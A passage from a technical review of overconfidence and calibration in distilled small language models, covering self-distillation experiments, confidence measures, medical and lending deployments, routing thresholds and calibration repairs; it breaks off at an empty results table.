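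In all eight comparisons with the untuned model, stated confidence rose but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank, once by only 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues write that distillation widened this gap, which their own figures contradict. Their claim that distillation worsens overconfidence is true only in the sense that stated confidence rose.

Distillation made stated confidence less informative in some cases. Zhang and colleagues measure how often a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, which gives half credit for ties, this measure gives none, so a model that always states 1.0 scores 0. On tool use, SDFT lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.396 to 0.085, which made its stated confidence almost useless for choosing which answers to double-check. But the score rose in six of the eight comparisons, so this loss isn't a general effect of the training.

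Zhang and colleagues also trained the models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and uses no teacher. Across two models and two tasks, GRPO produced a higher ECE than SDPO in three of the four comparisons. On chemistry, for example, Qwen3-8B reached an ECE of 0.169 after GRPO and 0.157 after SDPO. This weakens the case that copying a teacher that has access to the solution is the main cause of overconfidence, because models trained without such a teacher should then have been better calibrated.

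Student size made little difference. Zhang and colleagues applied SDFT to Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them stated a mean confidence near 1.0. They call the wider pattern a "scaling law of miscalibration". Yet among the twelve leading models they tested on the same chemistry questions, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated. ECE was 0.498 for MiniMax-M2.5, the least accurate, and 0.027 for Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate.

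### The test on an unfamiliar task

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on tool use with SDFT and tested it on chemistry. It answered 36.7% of the questions correctly, with a mean stated confidence of 0.961 and an ECE of 0.599. The training raised confidence and accuracy by about six points each and barely changed the ECE, which was 0.587 in the untuned model. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a "complete calibration collapse" because the model trained on chemistry had an ECE of 0.486.

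Training on chemistry and testing on tool use gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.329 compared with 0.324 for the untuned model. Olmo's ECE on tool use also changed little, from 0.367 to 0.381. One of the four out-of-domain tests showed clear harm. When Olmo was trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, its stated confidence rose from 0.831 to 0.903 while its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%, and its ECE rose from 0.492 to 0.574.

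The tests are small. The reported accuracies are consistent with sets of 210 chemistry questions and 68 tool-use tasks, so one tool-use answer changes accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Olmo's calibration on chemistry worsened mostly because its stated confidence rose, which is less subject to chance than a difference of two correct answers.

### Training on the student's own success rate

Zhang and colleagues propose a fix, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), that changes the target for the confidence line. For each training question, the student makes eight attempts without help, and a checker marks them. If three are right, the target confidence is 3/8, or 0.375. The method replaces the confidence in both the student's answer and the teacher's material with this figure, then trains as before. Because the confidence line comes last, the change has almost no effect on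 how the student learns its reasoning. New attempts during training keep the target in line with the student's current ability.

The number of attempts limits the possible targets. A single attempt can only give a target of 0 or 1, which teaches the student to be certain one way or the other. Models trained with four or fewer attempts stayed overconfident, and using more than eight brought little further benefit.

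On familiar questions, the repair lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.486 to 0.266 on chemistry and from 0.321 to 0.228 on tool use, without reducing accuracy. On tool use, the model's mean confidence was within one percentage point of its accuracy, so the remaining error came from overconfidence on some answers and underconfidence on others. The improvement over SDPO on chemistry was much smaller, from 0.157 to 0.141.

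In one tool-use example, a user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24. Both the ordinary student and the repaired one added optional settings the user hadn't requested, which counted as an error. The ordinary student gave a confidence of 1.00, and the repaired one gave 0.10.

After training on tool use, the repaired Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358 on chemistry, well below the ordinary student's 0.599. It answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with a mean stated confidence of 0.334, so it had become underconfident by about 11 points. Because the ECE is much larger than this gap, the model must still have been overconfident on some groups of answers. The two figures imply that underconfident groups contribute about 0.23 to the ECE and overconfident groups about 0.12.

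The same model had stated a confidence of 0.699 on tool use, so it did lower its confidence on the harder task. Within chemistry, though, it was no better than the ordinary student at giving right answers a higher confidence than wrong ones, scoring 0.348 on that measure compared with the student's 0.353. It seems to have learned something about which tasks are hard for it, but little about which unfamiliar questions are hard.

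The repair hardly transferred in the opposite direction. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 0.954 on tool use, but its accuracy was 64.7%. Its ECE was 0.307, compared with 0.329 for the ordinary student. Olmo's ECE fell from 0.574 to 0.371 on unfamiliar chemistry questions and from 0.381 to 0.320 on unfamiliar tool use. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model acquires a general skill of judging its own chances. ECE fell in all four tests, but reductions ranging from 0.02 to 0.24 are weak support for a general skill.

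After the repair, the smallest model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, answered about 58% of questions correctly, but its stated confidence was roughly 0.3. Zhang and colleagues present this as an accurate signal of the model's limits, but the model is underconfident by nearly 30 percentage points. An organisation that sent every low-confidence question to a larger model would send many that the small one could have answered correctly.

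### From a better-informed copy to a larger teacher

A larger teacher normally gets the same question as its student, without a solution. The teacher's chance of success then depends only on the question, so the information gap proposition doesn't apply. A student with enough capacity and training data could in principle learn how often its teacher succeeds on each kind of question. The entropy collapse proposition doesn't apply either, because the teacher has no extra material that lowers its entropy. A larger teacher may still be more confident than its student, but this would have to be measured.

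Optimism bias does closely resemble the overconfidence in the earlier example, where a student copies "95% sure" from a more accurate teacher. That student's overconfidence should usually be smaller than in these experiments, because a teacher that hasn't read the solution will sometimes be unsure.

Some of the certainty in Zhang and colleagues' experiments may also come from the wording of the prompt. The example answer in their SDFT prompt for tool use ends with "Confidence: 1.0", and the teacher may have copied that number. Showing the teacher the solution without a confidence line would test this.

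The repair is easier than the theory to apply to a larger teacher, because its targets come from the student's own attempts. It normally needs an answer key or a checker. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that needs neither, in which the target is the share of the student's attempts that agree with the teacher's answer. On familiar chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.271 with this target and 0.266 with the answer key.

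With a larger teacher, the same method would train the student to state how often it agrees with the teacher. If the student learned this well, the limit derived earlier would also apply to its stated confidence, so its overconfidence gap in domain could not exceed the teacher's error rate.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its 8-billion-parameter student

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made this student by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on reasoning traces from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. This is hard-label fine-tuning, since the student trained on the teacher's text.

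On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, the student answered 6.3% of the questions correctly. Three measures of its internal confidence averaged 0.714, 0.726 and 0.653. None of them estimates the probability that the final answer is right, so their differences from accuracy, 59 to 66 points, can't be read as an overconfidence gap.

The 0.714 comes from RCC (recurrent confidence chain), which averages the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It gives weight to tokens that the model's internal states link to the previous step, and blends each step's value with those of earlier steps. Most tokens in a trace are easy to predict from earlier tokens, so the average can be high even when the decisive step is a guess.

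The 0.726 comes from DeepConf, which looks at the five most likely tokens at each position. Gani and colleagues compute

$$C=\frac{1}{8}\left(-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\log p_j\right)$$

and cap the result at 1, where *p*ⱼ is the probability of the *j*-th token. The score is high when the alternatives to the top token are very improbable. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.41, and a top probability of 0.999 with four alternatives at 0.00025 gives 0.83. Gani and colleagues chose to divide by 8 because it suited the range of scores in their preliminary runs. Dividing by 10 would have turned 0.726 into about 0.58 without any change in the model.

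The 0.653 measures agreement among samples on single steps of the trace rather than on final answers. For up to 20 steps per trace, Gani and colleagues had the model generate ten continuations from the text just before the step, and a small judge model checked whether each was consistent with the original step. A model can follow a wrong line of reasoning consistently. In one story about a logbook that someone moves, QwQ-32B named the wrong place in three short steps and scored 1.000, while DeepSeek-R1's student found the right place after a long deliberation and scored 0.535.

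The averages are also a poor guide to which tasks a model can do. The student's DeepConf score was higher on Humanity's Last Exam than on LegalBench, a set of legal questions, where the score was 0.674 and the student answered 76.2% of questions correctly. The pattern is not unique to distilled students. QwQ-32B, which its developer trained to reason with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, answered 11.2% of the exam correctly and had scores between 0.607 and 0.820.

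The measures are more useful for comparing models on the same questions. Gani and colleagues compared the student with the full DeepSeek-R1 on Humanity's Last Exam and SuperGPQA, and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate how assertive each step sounded. The student was less accurate on both sets, yet its wording was more assertive and its DeepConf scores were higher, consistent with the worry about small students. But Gani and colleagues ran a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1, which may not be the exact version that generated the student's training text.

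Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model built on the same base, had very high DeepConf scores but used much more hesitant wording than the student of DeepSeek-R1, whose DeepConf scores were lower. Someone who measured only one of these two kinds of confidence would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

The study's main score measures how closely a model's wording matches its internal confidence, whether or not its answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the student scored 0.785 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.736, although the student was nearly always wrong. The student's wording matched its DeepConf scores because both indicated fairly high confidence.

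Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary chat models with versions fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. This is closer to a controlled test of hard-label fine-tuning, because each pair starts from the same model. The table shows how assertive the wording was, along with two of the internal measures, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and test | Assertiveness, before | After | RCC, before | After | DeepConf, before | After |
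|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.793 | 0.634 | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 | 0.463 | 0.841 | 0.888 | 0.739 | 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.974 | 0.750 | 0.943 | 0.927 | 0.964 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 | 0.584 | 0.911 | 0.925 | 0.909 | 0.822 |

AIME is an American school mathematics competition. In all four rows, the student model sounded less sure after training, while the internal measures changed less and in no consistent direction. DeepSeek-R1 often questions and corrects itself as it works, and the students learned to write the same way. Training on a larger model's text therefore doesn't automatically produce the confident tone that people worry about. A student picks up whatever tone the text has, and a hesitant tone may be no better guide to its errors than a confident one. The comparison doesn't include accuracy,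 so it can't show whether the added hesitation was in the wrong answers.

### Training away expressions of doubt

Doubt in a trace can also help a model find its mistakes. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when training removes this doubt. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another student of DeepSeek-R1. They gave it 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only some of the time, varied the amount of help it received, and counted how often it used ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm".

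| Material the model saw | Answers right | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

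When given the full solution, the model used about a twentieth as many doubt words. Much of the drop came from its answers being a seventh as long, but doubt words also made up a smaller share of the text. The count is crude, since "check" and "actually" don't always express doubt.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. One copy trained on answers the model wrote from the problem alone, and its scores barely changed. Another copy trained on answers the model wrote after being given the full solution. Its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME24, the 2024 edition of the competition, and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500, a larger and easier set.

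Every training answer was correct, so inherited errors can't explain the loss. The answers also didn't come from a model with more knowledge in its weights, but they contained short, direct reasoning that the model could produce only because it had the solution. Without the solution, it imitated the directness and lost the chance to notice and correct its mistakes. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of the missing expressions of doubt from that of the shorter reasoning, because the two changed together.

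*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar experiment with two other models. After fine-tuning on 800 of its own correct traces with the doubt suppressed, Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7% to 3.3% on AIME24, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so these drops amount to four questions and two questions. Robert and Qader warn that two runs of the same model on such a test can differ by up to 15 points. Kim and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because the drop is larger and appears on four tests, including the 500-question MATH500.

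On-policy self-distillation did similar damage. Kim and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a broad set of mathematics problems with SDPO, which Zhang and colleagues also used, and tested it on competitions outside that set. When the teacher was given the full solution, performance fell by about 40% on AIME24 and 15% on AMC23. Withholding the solution's reasoning trace from the teacher made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. GRPO, which has no teacher, raised accuracy slightly on both competitions.

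The damage may not show up on the training problems. GRPO and the milder form of SDPO reached similar training scores with Qwen3-8B, but the SDPO model got steadily worse on AIME24 as training went on.

In chemistry, by contrast, SDPO shortened the answers and quickly improved accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the questions are. When questions are much alike, a model can learn a direct route to the answer, so it loses less by no longer reconsidering than it would on varied or unfamiliar problems. This may be why Zhang and colleagues saw the overconfidence gap shrink on chemistry, where accuracy rose faster than stated confidence. If confidence rose in the same way on unfamiliar mathematics while accuracy fell, the gap would widen. These mathematics results include only accuracy and word counts, so testing this would require measuring the models' confidence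 on the same problems.

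## Released small models and private deployment

Several of these experiments used Qwen3-8B as the untuned starting point, but it had already been distilled from larger models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages, including two rounds of reinforcement learning. It trained the smaller ones, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, by "strong-to-weak distillation", first on text written by larger Qwen3 models and then on those models' token probabilities. This took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage method.

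Qwen3-8B had already been distilled once before Zhang and colleagues trained it, so they measured the effect of a second round. The first round may have caused some of the overconfidence the model showed before their training, but no one has published a Qwen3-8B trained without a teacher for comparison.

### How developers make small models

The Qwen3 report describes preliminary experiments in which distillation improved both the students' first answers and the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right. This suggests that distillation did not leave the students certain of a single answer, because a model that repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra attempts. This is only indirect evidence about confidence, since a student can vary its answers and still state 95% confidence in each.

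The larger models' training data may have affected how the small ones express doubt. To give the larger models initial examples of reasoning, Alibaba collected worked solutions from QwQ-32B and removed those that had wrong final answers or clearly showed guesswork. Removing guesses is sensible because they make poor examples of reasoning, but it may also have left the larger models' outputs with few examples of how to respond when a model can't find the answer.

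Google also used distillation for its Gemma 3 models, in both pretraining and instruction tuning, according to a summary in *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a study of language models for industrial 3D printing. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* found that the pretrained Gemma 3 4B was well calibrated on the exam it used, but the instruction-tuned version was not. Distillation in pretraining is evidently compatible with good calibration, at least on that exam. Instruction tuning combined more distillation with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which of the two made calibration worse.

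Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes both stages as similar to Gemma 3's, which suggests the newer models are also students. Google also included training examples that encourage hedging and refusals, and reports that these examples improved factuality scores without lowering other scores. None of the benchmarks in the report's main results table measures calibration, so it is unclear whether the models hedge on the right questions. Kang and colleagues' experiments showed that this depends on which training questions are paired with refusals.

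Small models that read images can also be distilled from larger ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using strong-to-weak distillation to train the model's lightweight versions, which have 2 to 8 billion parameters.

### Why organisations run and adapt them

Privacy is the usual reason to keep a model in-house. Pawelek's *Distillation by Prompt* describes a lender that screens bank statements, each with 50 to 750 transactions. Sending these to an outside company's model raises problems of data protection and of where the data may be stored. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, by Kim, Schramm and colleagues, points out that hospitals can also meet privacy requirements with closed models in some set-ups, so privacy alone doesn't settle the choice. Open models may also cost less, and a hospital that has downloaded one can keep using the same version,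 whereas a supplier can withdraw a cloud model.

Small organisations can afford the hardware. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, needs 4.6 gigabytes of memory for its weights in the standard format and 0.8 gigabytes in a compressed format for phones. Google says this compression has little effect on quality. An operator would still have to check its effect on calibration, because published test results for the standard version may not apply to the compressed one.

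Many organisations also adapt the models they download. Golden and Mahvar (2026), in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, present Google's open medical models as starting points that developers should evaluate and adapt to their own uses. *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026) describes adapting Gemma 4 E2B to Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, for use on consumer hardware. Gemma's vocabulary suits widely used languages and breaks Assamese words into many small pieces. This could distort a confidence score that averages token probabilities, because the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict after the first.

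When an organisation fine-tunes a released model on a cloud model's answers, the resulting student has two teachers, the one its developer used and the cloud model. Alibaba could use the probabilities from its own teachers, which *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) calls white-box distillation, but a hospital or lender with a closed teacher will often have only text. The released model may already be overconfident, and the organisation's tuning may reduce or increase that overconfidence.

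### Measurements in medicine

For its radiology test RadLE 2.0, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India asked 16 models to diagnose 200 cases, rate their confidence from 0 to 4, and answer "I don't know" when they couldn't tell. The open-weight models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. They were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

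The scoring penalises such behaviour. A correct answer at full confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so a fully confident answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above 50%. The maximum over the 200 cases is 2,000 points. A model that answered every case at full confidence and got 30% right would score 600 − 1,400 = −800. If it had declined 100 of the 140 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 200 with no more medical knowledge. The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

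The Decoder's account does not identify which of the 16 models were trained on a larger model's outputs, so the result can't be attributed to distillation. Several leading commercial models also made many highly confident misdiagnoses, so the fault is not confined to small or open models. The laboratory has announced a full paper analyzing the types of error. If it includes each model's size and training history, readers could at least check whether models known to be distilled decline to answer less often than other models of similar accuracy.

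RadLE also can't show how often a model would make errors in everyday hospital work. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version as a deliberately unrepresentative set of complex cases. Radiology trainees got 45% of those cases right, and board-certified radiologists got 83%. A model that does badly on them may do much better on routine scans, but an operator would need to know whether a given case was routine or complex.

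*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* tested nine systems on chest X-ray questions and found that three did not use the image at all and reported high confidence on wrong answers. The best system that could see the images was only 5.7 percentage points more accurate than a model that read just the text. If an answer depends only on the wording of the question, the model's confidence cannot reflect what is in the X-ray and may be a poor guide to the diagnosis. This would be a problem with or without a teacher model, and the comparison between systems does not isolate the effect of distillation.

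### Measurements in finance

In Wang's test on company filings, Qwen3-8B repeated its original answers far more consistently than Llama-3.1-8B did. The two models also differ in their developer, pretraining data and later training, so the comparison doesn't show whether Qwen's teacher caused this. More consistent answers are a fault only if they aren't also more accurate.

At Pawelek's lender, the model running on private hardware was Gemma 3 27B, which is larger than most of the students discussed here but ran in compressed form on a single workstation. It read bank statements and gave each loan applicant a score from 0 to 10. Pawelek compared its scores on 140 applications with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cloud model already in use.

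The private model scored applicants 1.36 points higher on average than the cloud model. Its scores clustered at 7 and 8, while the cloud model's clustered at 2 and 3. Yet the two ranked applicants about equally well, with AUROC values of 0.743 and 0.742 when measured against human underwriters' decisions. If the lender had kept a rule that passed every score of 5 or more, switching from the cloud model to the private one would have let many more applicants through.

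The instructions may have caused part of the difference. They included a rule to centre scores on 6 or 7, because about 60% of past loans had been profitable. But that figure covered only approved loans, and fewer than 30% of applications became loans. The cloud model did not follow the rule, and its scores averaged 2.95. The private model's scores were higher and closer to 6 or 7, so its apparent optimism may partly come from following a bad rule.

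This study is small and self-published, and the lender prompted the model without fine-tuning it. Google had distilled Gemma 3, but Pawelek's comparison has no undistilled version, so it can't show whether distillation caused the higher scores. It does show that a threshold chosen for one model can stop working when the model is changed, even without any loss of skill.

### Passing difficult queries to a larger model

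A private system can pass a query to a person or a larger model when the small model's confidence falls below a threshold. If the small model is overconfident, too many of its wrong answers are kept. Underconfidence makes the system pass on queries that the small model could have answered, which costs money and may send private data to an outside company.

In *Confident or Seek Stronger*, Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of routing with eight small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, 14 question sets and eight ways of measuring confidence. They passed the queries with the lowest confidence scores to either Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o mini.

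Stated confidence consistently did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The best methods were a score based on the answer's token probabilities and probes trained to predict whether the answer was right. Some methods worked on one task and failed on another. For example, asking Phi-3.5-mini whether its own answer was true and using the probability of "True" as the confidence score worked well on simple arithmetic but badly on CommonsenseQA.

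Confidence scores can still be useful when the method of estimating them suits the task. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, the 4-billion-parameter Danube-3.1 nearly matched GPT-4o mini on the fifth of queries where Danube was most confident. An operator could handle those queries on the device with little loss of accuracy.

For unfamiliar tasks, the most important result from Chuang and colleagues is that the spread of confidence values had nearly the same shape on all 14 question sets and depended mainly on the model and the method of measurement. They see this as an advantage because an operator can set a threshold on existing questions and predict what share of new queries it will pass on. In their tests, thresholds chosen from 13 question sets gave almost the same results on the remaining set as thresholds chosen from that set.

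A fixed spread of confidence, however, harms calibration. If mean confidence stays the same on a harder task, each percentage point of lost accuracy adds a point to the overconfidence gap.

The threshold has the same weakness. Suppose it passes on the 20% of queries on which the model is least confident. On a familiar task where 10 answers in 100 are wrong, those 20 queries could include every error. On an unfamiliar task where 50 in 100 are wrong, the threshold still passes on about 20. Even if all 20 are errors, 30 of the 80 answers the system keeps are wrong. It is therefore easier to predict how many queries the threshold will pass on than how many errors will remain.

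Chuang and colleagues do not separate distilled models from others, so their results can't show whether distillation makes routing worse. They also dropped queries where a model gave no confidence, which an operator can't do with real users. The spread of stated confidence is not nearly constant for every model. After the repair by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was much lower on chemistry than on tool use.

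### Detecting errors on new questions

Chuang and colleagues found that probes did well even when trained on other question sets. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) reports much weaker results for two small models, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM2-1.7B. A simple probe was trained on one set of prompts and tested on 193 new ones. On the new prompts, its AUROC was 0.557 for Gemma, in the better of two versions, and 0.519 for SmolLM2, where 0.5 is chance.

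The amount of training data may explain the disagreement. SmolLM2's probe learned from 100 prompts, while each of Chuang and colleagues' probes learned from 13 whole question sets. A probe trained on only 100 examples can easily pick up stylistic features unrelated to whether an answer is right.

The share of SmolLM2's answers that passed also fell on the new prompts, from 56% to 4.7% (9 of 193). With so few right answers, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1, so the probe may have had some ability that the test was too small to detect. The fall shows a risk of relying on error detection, since a detector tuned on material where half the answers are right may face new material where almost none are. Neither model was fine-tuned on a teacher's answers, so this experiment can't show how such tuning would affect error detection.

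### What users see

When a system shows no confidence figure, users have only the text to judge by. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study of people who read chest images with suggestions from a language model. Better explanations made the readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

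A student that has learned to write like its teacher without learning what its teacher knows could do particular harm here, because it would give good explanations for wrong answers. This is an inference, since the study did not compare students with other models. The study did find that collaboration was more successful when the model's confidence was higher (odds ratio 3.82, where 1 would mean no association). Confidence was therefore a useful signal in that setting, and hiding it from users altogether would be a mistake if it is reliable on their kind of case.

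### How an average hides the fault

Suppose a private system receives 900 queries like those in its fine-tuning data and 100 unlike them. Its mean confidence is 90% on both groups, consistent with the nearly constant spread that Chuang and colleagues found.

| Queries | Number | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 90% | 87% | 3 points | 117 |
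| Unfamiliar | 100 | 90% | 68% | 22 points | 32 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 85.1% | 4.9 points | 149 |

The 4.9-point gap is an average that matches neither group and hides how poorly calibrated the model is on unfamiliar queries. When it reports 90% confidence on those queries, it is wrong about one time in three. If *w* is the share of unfamiliar queries, the overall gap is 3 + 19*w* points, so it would rise to 12.5 points if half the queries were unfamiliar, even with no change in the model. A new department or product could suddenly cause that shift.

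The average can also hide the fault. If the model were underconfident by 2 points on the familiar queries, the combined gap would be only 0.4 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) would reveal the fault only if the two groups' answers fell into different confidence bins.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they tested LLaMA-65B on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, its ECE was lower on the combined questions than on most individual subjects. In their five-subject example, the virology ECE was about 0.07, three and a half times the combined ECE.

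They also chose a confidence threshold on the combined questions, aiming for 90% of the answers above it to be right, and applied it to narrower mixtures of subjects. The threshold met its target on 64% of the mixtures with PaLM2-Large, a large Google model, and on 59% with LLaMA-65B. An operator who chose a threshold this way would miss the target on more than a third of such mixtures, and the combined figures would not show it. These are large models from before 2024, so the percentages may not carry over to small students, but with any model, a threshold that meets its target on combined questions can miss it on narrower mixtures.

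Molas (2026) makes a related argument in *Jev can't be calibrated* about Jev, a commercial classifier that attaches a probability to each decision. Jev gives two companies the same probability for the same input, even if their data differ, so its probabilities can be calibrated for one company and miscalibrated for the other, whatever the developer found in its own tests. The same applies to a released language model, so a good calibration score from the developer does not replace a check on the deploying company's own data.

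### What an operator would have to record

None of these measurements comes from a student model that an organisation had privately fine-tuned on a teacher's answers and deployed. RadLE and the routing study tested released models on prepared questions, and the lender's model ran privately but was not fine-tuned. Shum and colleagues' warning about private deployment therefore still rests on laboratory tests. The organisations that run such students are best placed to supply the missing evidence.

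For each query, an operator would need to store the answer, the confidence and how the system measured it, and whether the system answered, declined or passed the query on. The record should also identify the model version, compression and prompt, because each can change the confidence. For Qwen3 models, it should include any limit on reasoning length. A developer can make these models answer from an unfinished chain of thought, which might affect accuracy and confidence differently.

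The correct answer is harder to obtain. Staff usually check the low-confidence queries that the system passes to them, so someone also has to check a random sample of the rest to find confident errors. In some work, the correct answer never becomes known. Pawelek notes that about 70% of loan applicants are rejected, so nobody can find out whether lending to them would have been profitable.

The sample must also contain enough unfamiliar queries. In the example above, a random check of 200 answers would include about 20 unfamiliar ones. The accuracy estimate for those 20 would have a standard error of about 10 points, so a 22-point gap would only just be distinguishable from sampling error. To estimate accuracy on unfamiliar queries to within 5 points, the operator would need about 330 of them. Molas likewise suggests that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough to correct a model's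 probabilities on local data. To tell familiar queries from unfamiliar ones, the operator has to keep the fine-tuning data, or at least a description of its tasks and subjects.

These records would show whether the student is overconfident and whether it is worse on unfamiliar tasks. To find out whether private tuning caused the overconfidence, the operator should also run the checked queries through the model as it was before that tuning. If the earlier version is just as overconfident, the organisation's own training data did not cause the problem, though the developer's distillation might have.

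To distinguish inherited errors from those with other causes, an operator needs the teacher's answers to the same queries. The teacher is often a cloud model, so getting those answers may expose medical or financial details that private deployment was meant to protect. The operator could remove personal details from the queries first, as the lender did with its transaction lists, or choose an open teacher that it can run on its own hardware.

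Publishing the results need not expose any queries. For each task type and confidence bin, outsiders need only the number of answers, the number correct and the mean confidence. They could then calculate the ECE and the overconfidence gap separately for familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and compare them with the same figures for the model before tuning.

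## Repairs tested on tasks outside the training data

Most repairs for overconfidence need questions with known answers, and an organisation usually has those only for tasks it already handles. A repair fitted on those tasks is much more useful if it also works on others. Shum and colleagues adjusted the teacher's probabilities before training the student, but an operator usually starts with a model that has already been trained.

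### Temperature scaling and fine-tuning on an answer key

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, compared repairs on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were badly calibrated after preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The researchers fitted the repairs on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and the medical set MedMCQA, then tested them on 2,000 other questions from those sets and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option letter it chose.

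Temperature scaling needs labelled questions and the model's raw scores, but almost no computation. Calibration-aware fine-tuning, which Xiao and colleagues propose, also needs the model's weights and suitable GPUs. It is hard-label fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict the correct letter from an answer key instead of a teacher's answers. Training takes five passes and changes only a small set of added weights. Despite the method's name, the reported version has no calibration term in its loss, because adding one made little difference.

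| Model | Untreated ECE, in domain | Out | Temperature scaling, in domain | Out | Fine-tuning, in domain | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.099 | 0.065 | 0.042 |

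Fine-tuning gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in domain for every model. On ARC-Challenge, its advantage vanished for Llama-Tulu and reversed for Vicuna but remained large for OLMo 2 and Mistral. Temperature scaling removed 74% of Vicuna's out-of-domain error but only 12% of OLMo 2's, a difference that an operator could not have predicted from the in-domain results.

ARC-Challenge is a mild test of how the repairs work on unfamiliar tasks. Its subject matter is close to OpenBookQA's, and all four models were more accurate on it than on the in-domain questions, while overconfidence is more likely to be a problem when accuracy falls. Llama-Tulu, for instance, answered 78% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly and 62% of the in-domain ones.

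### A reward for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

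$$R=z-(q-z)^2.$$

With a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one receives −0.81. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and that maximum is *p*². The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right.

A logarithmic penalty would not work as well, although it is also a proper score. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0 points, while an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn less than 0 on average.

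Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The out-of-domain figures below are averages over six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, in domain | ECE, in domain | Accuracy, out | ECE, out |
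|---|---|---|---|---|
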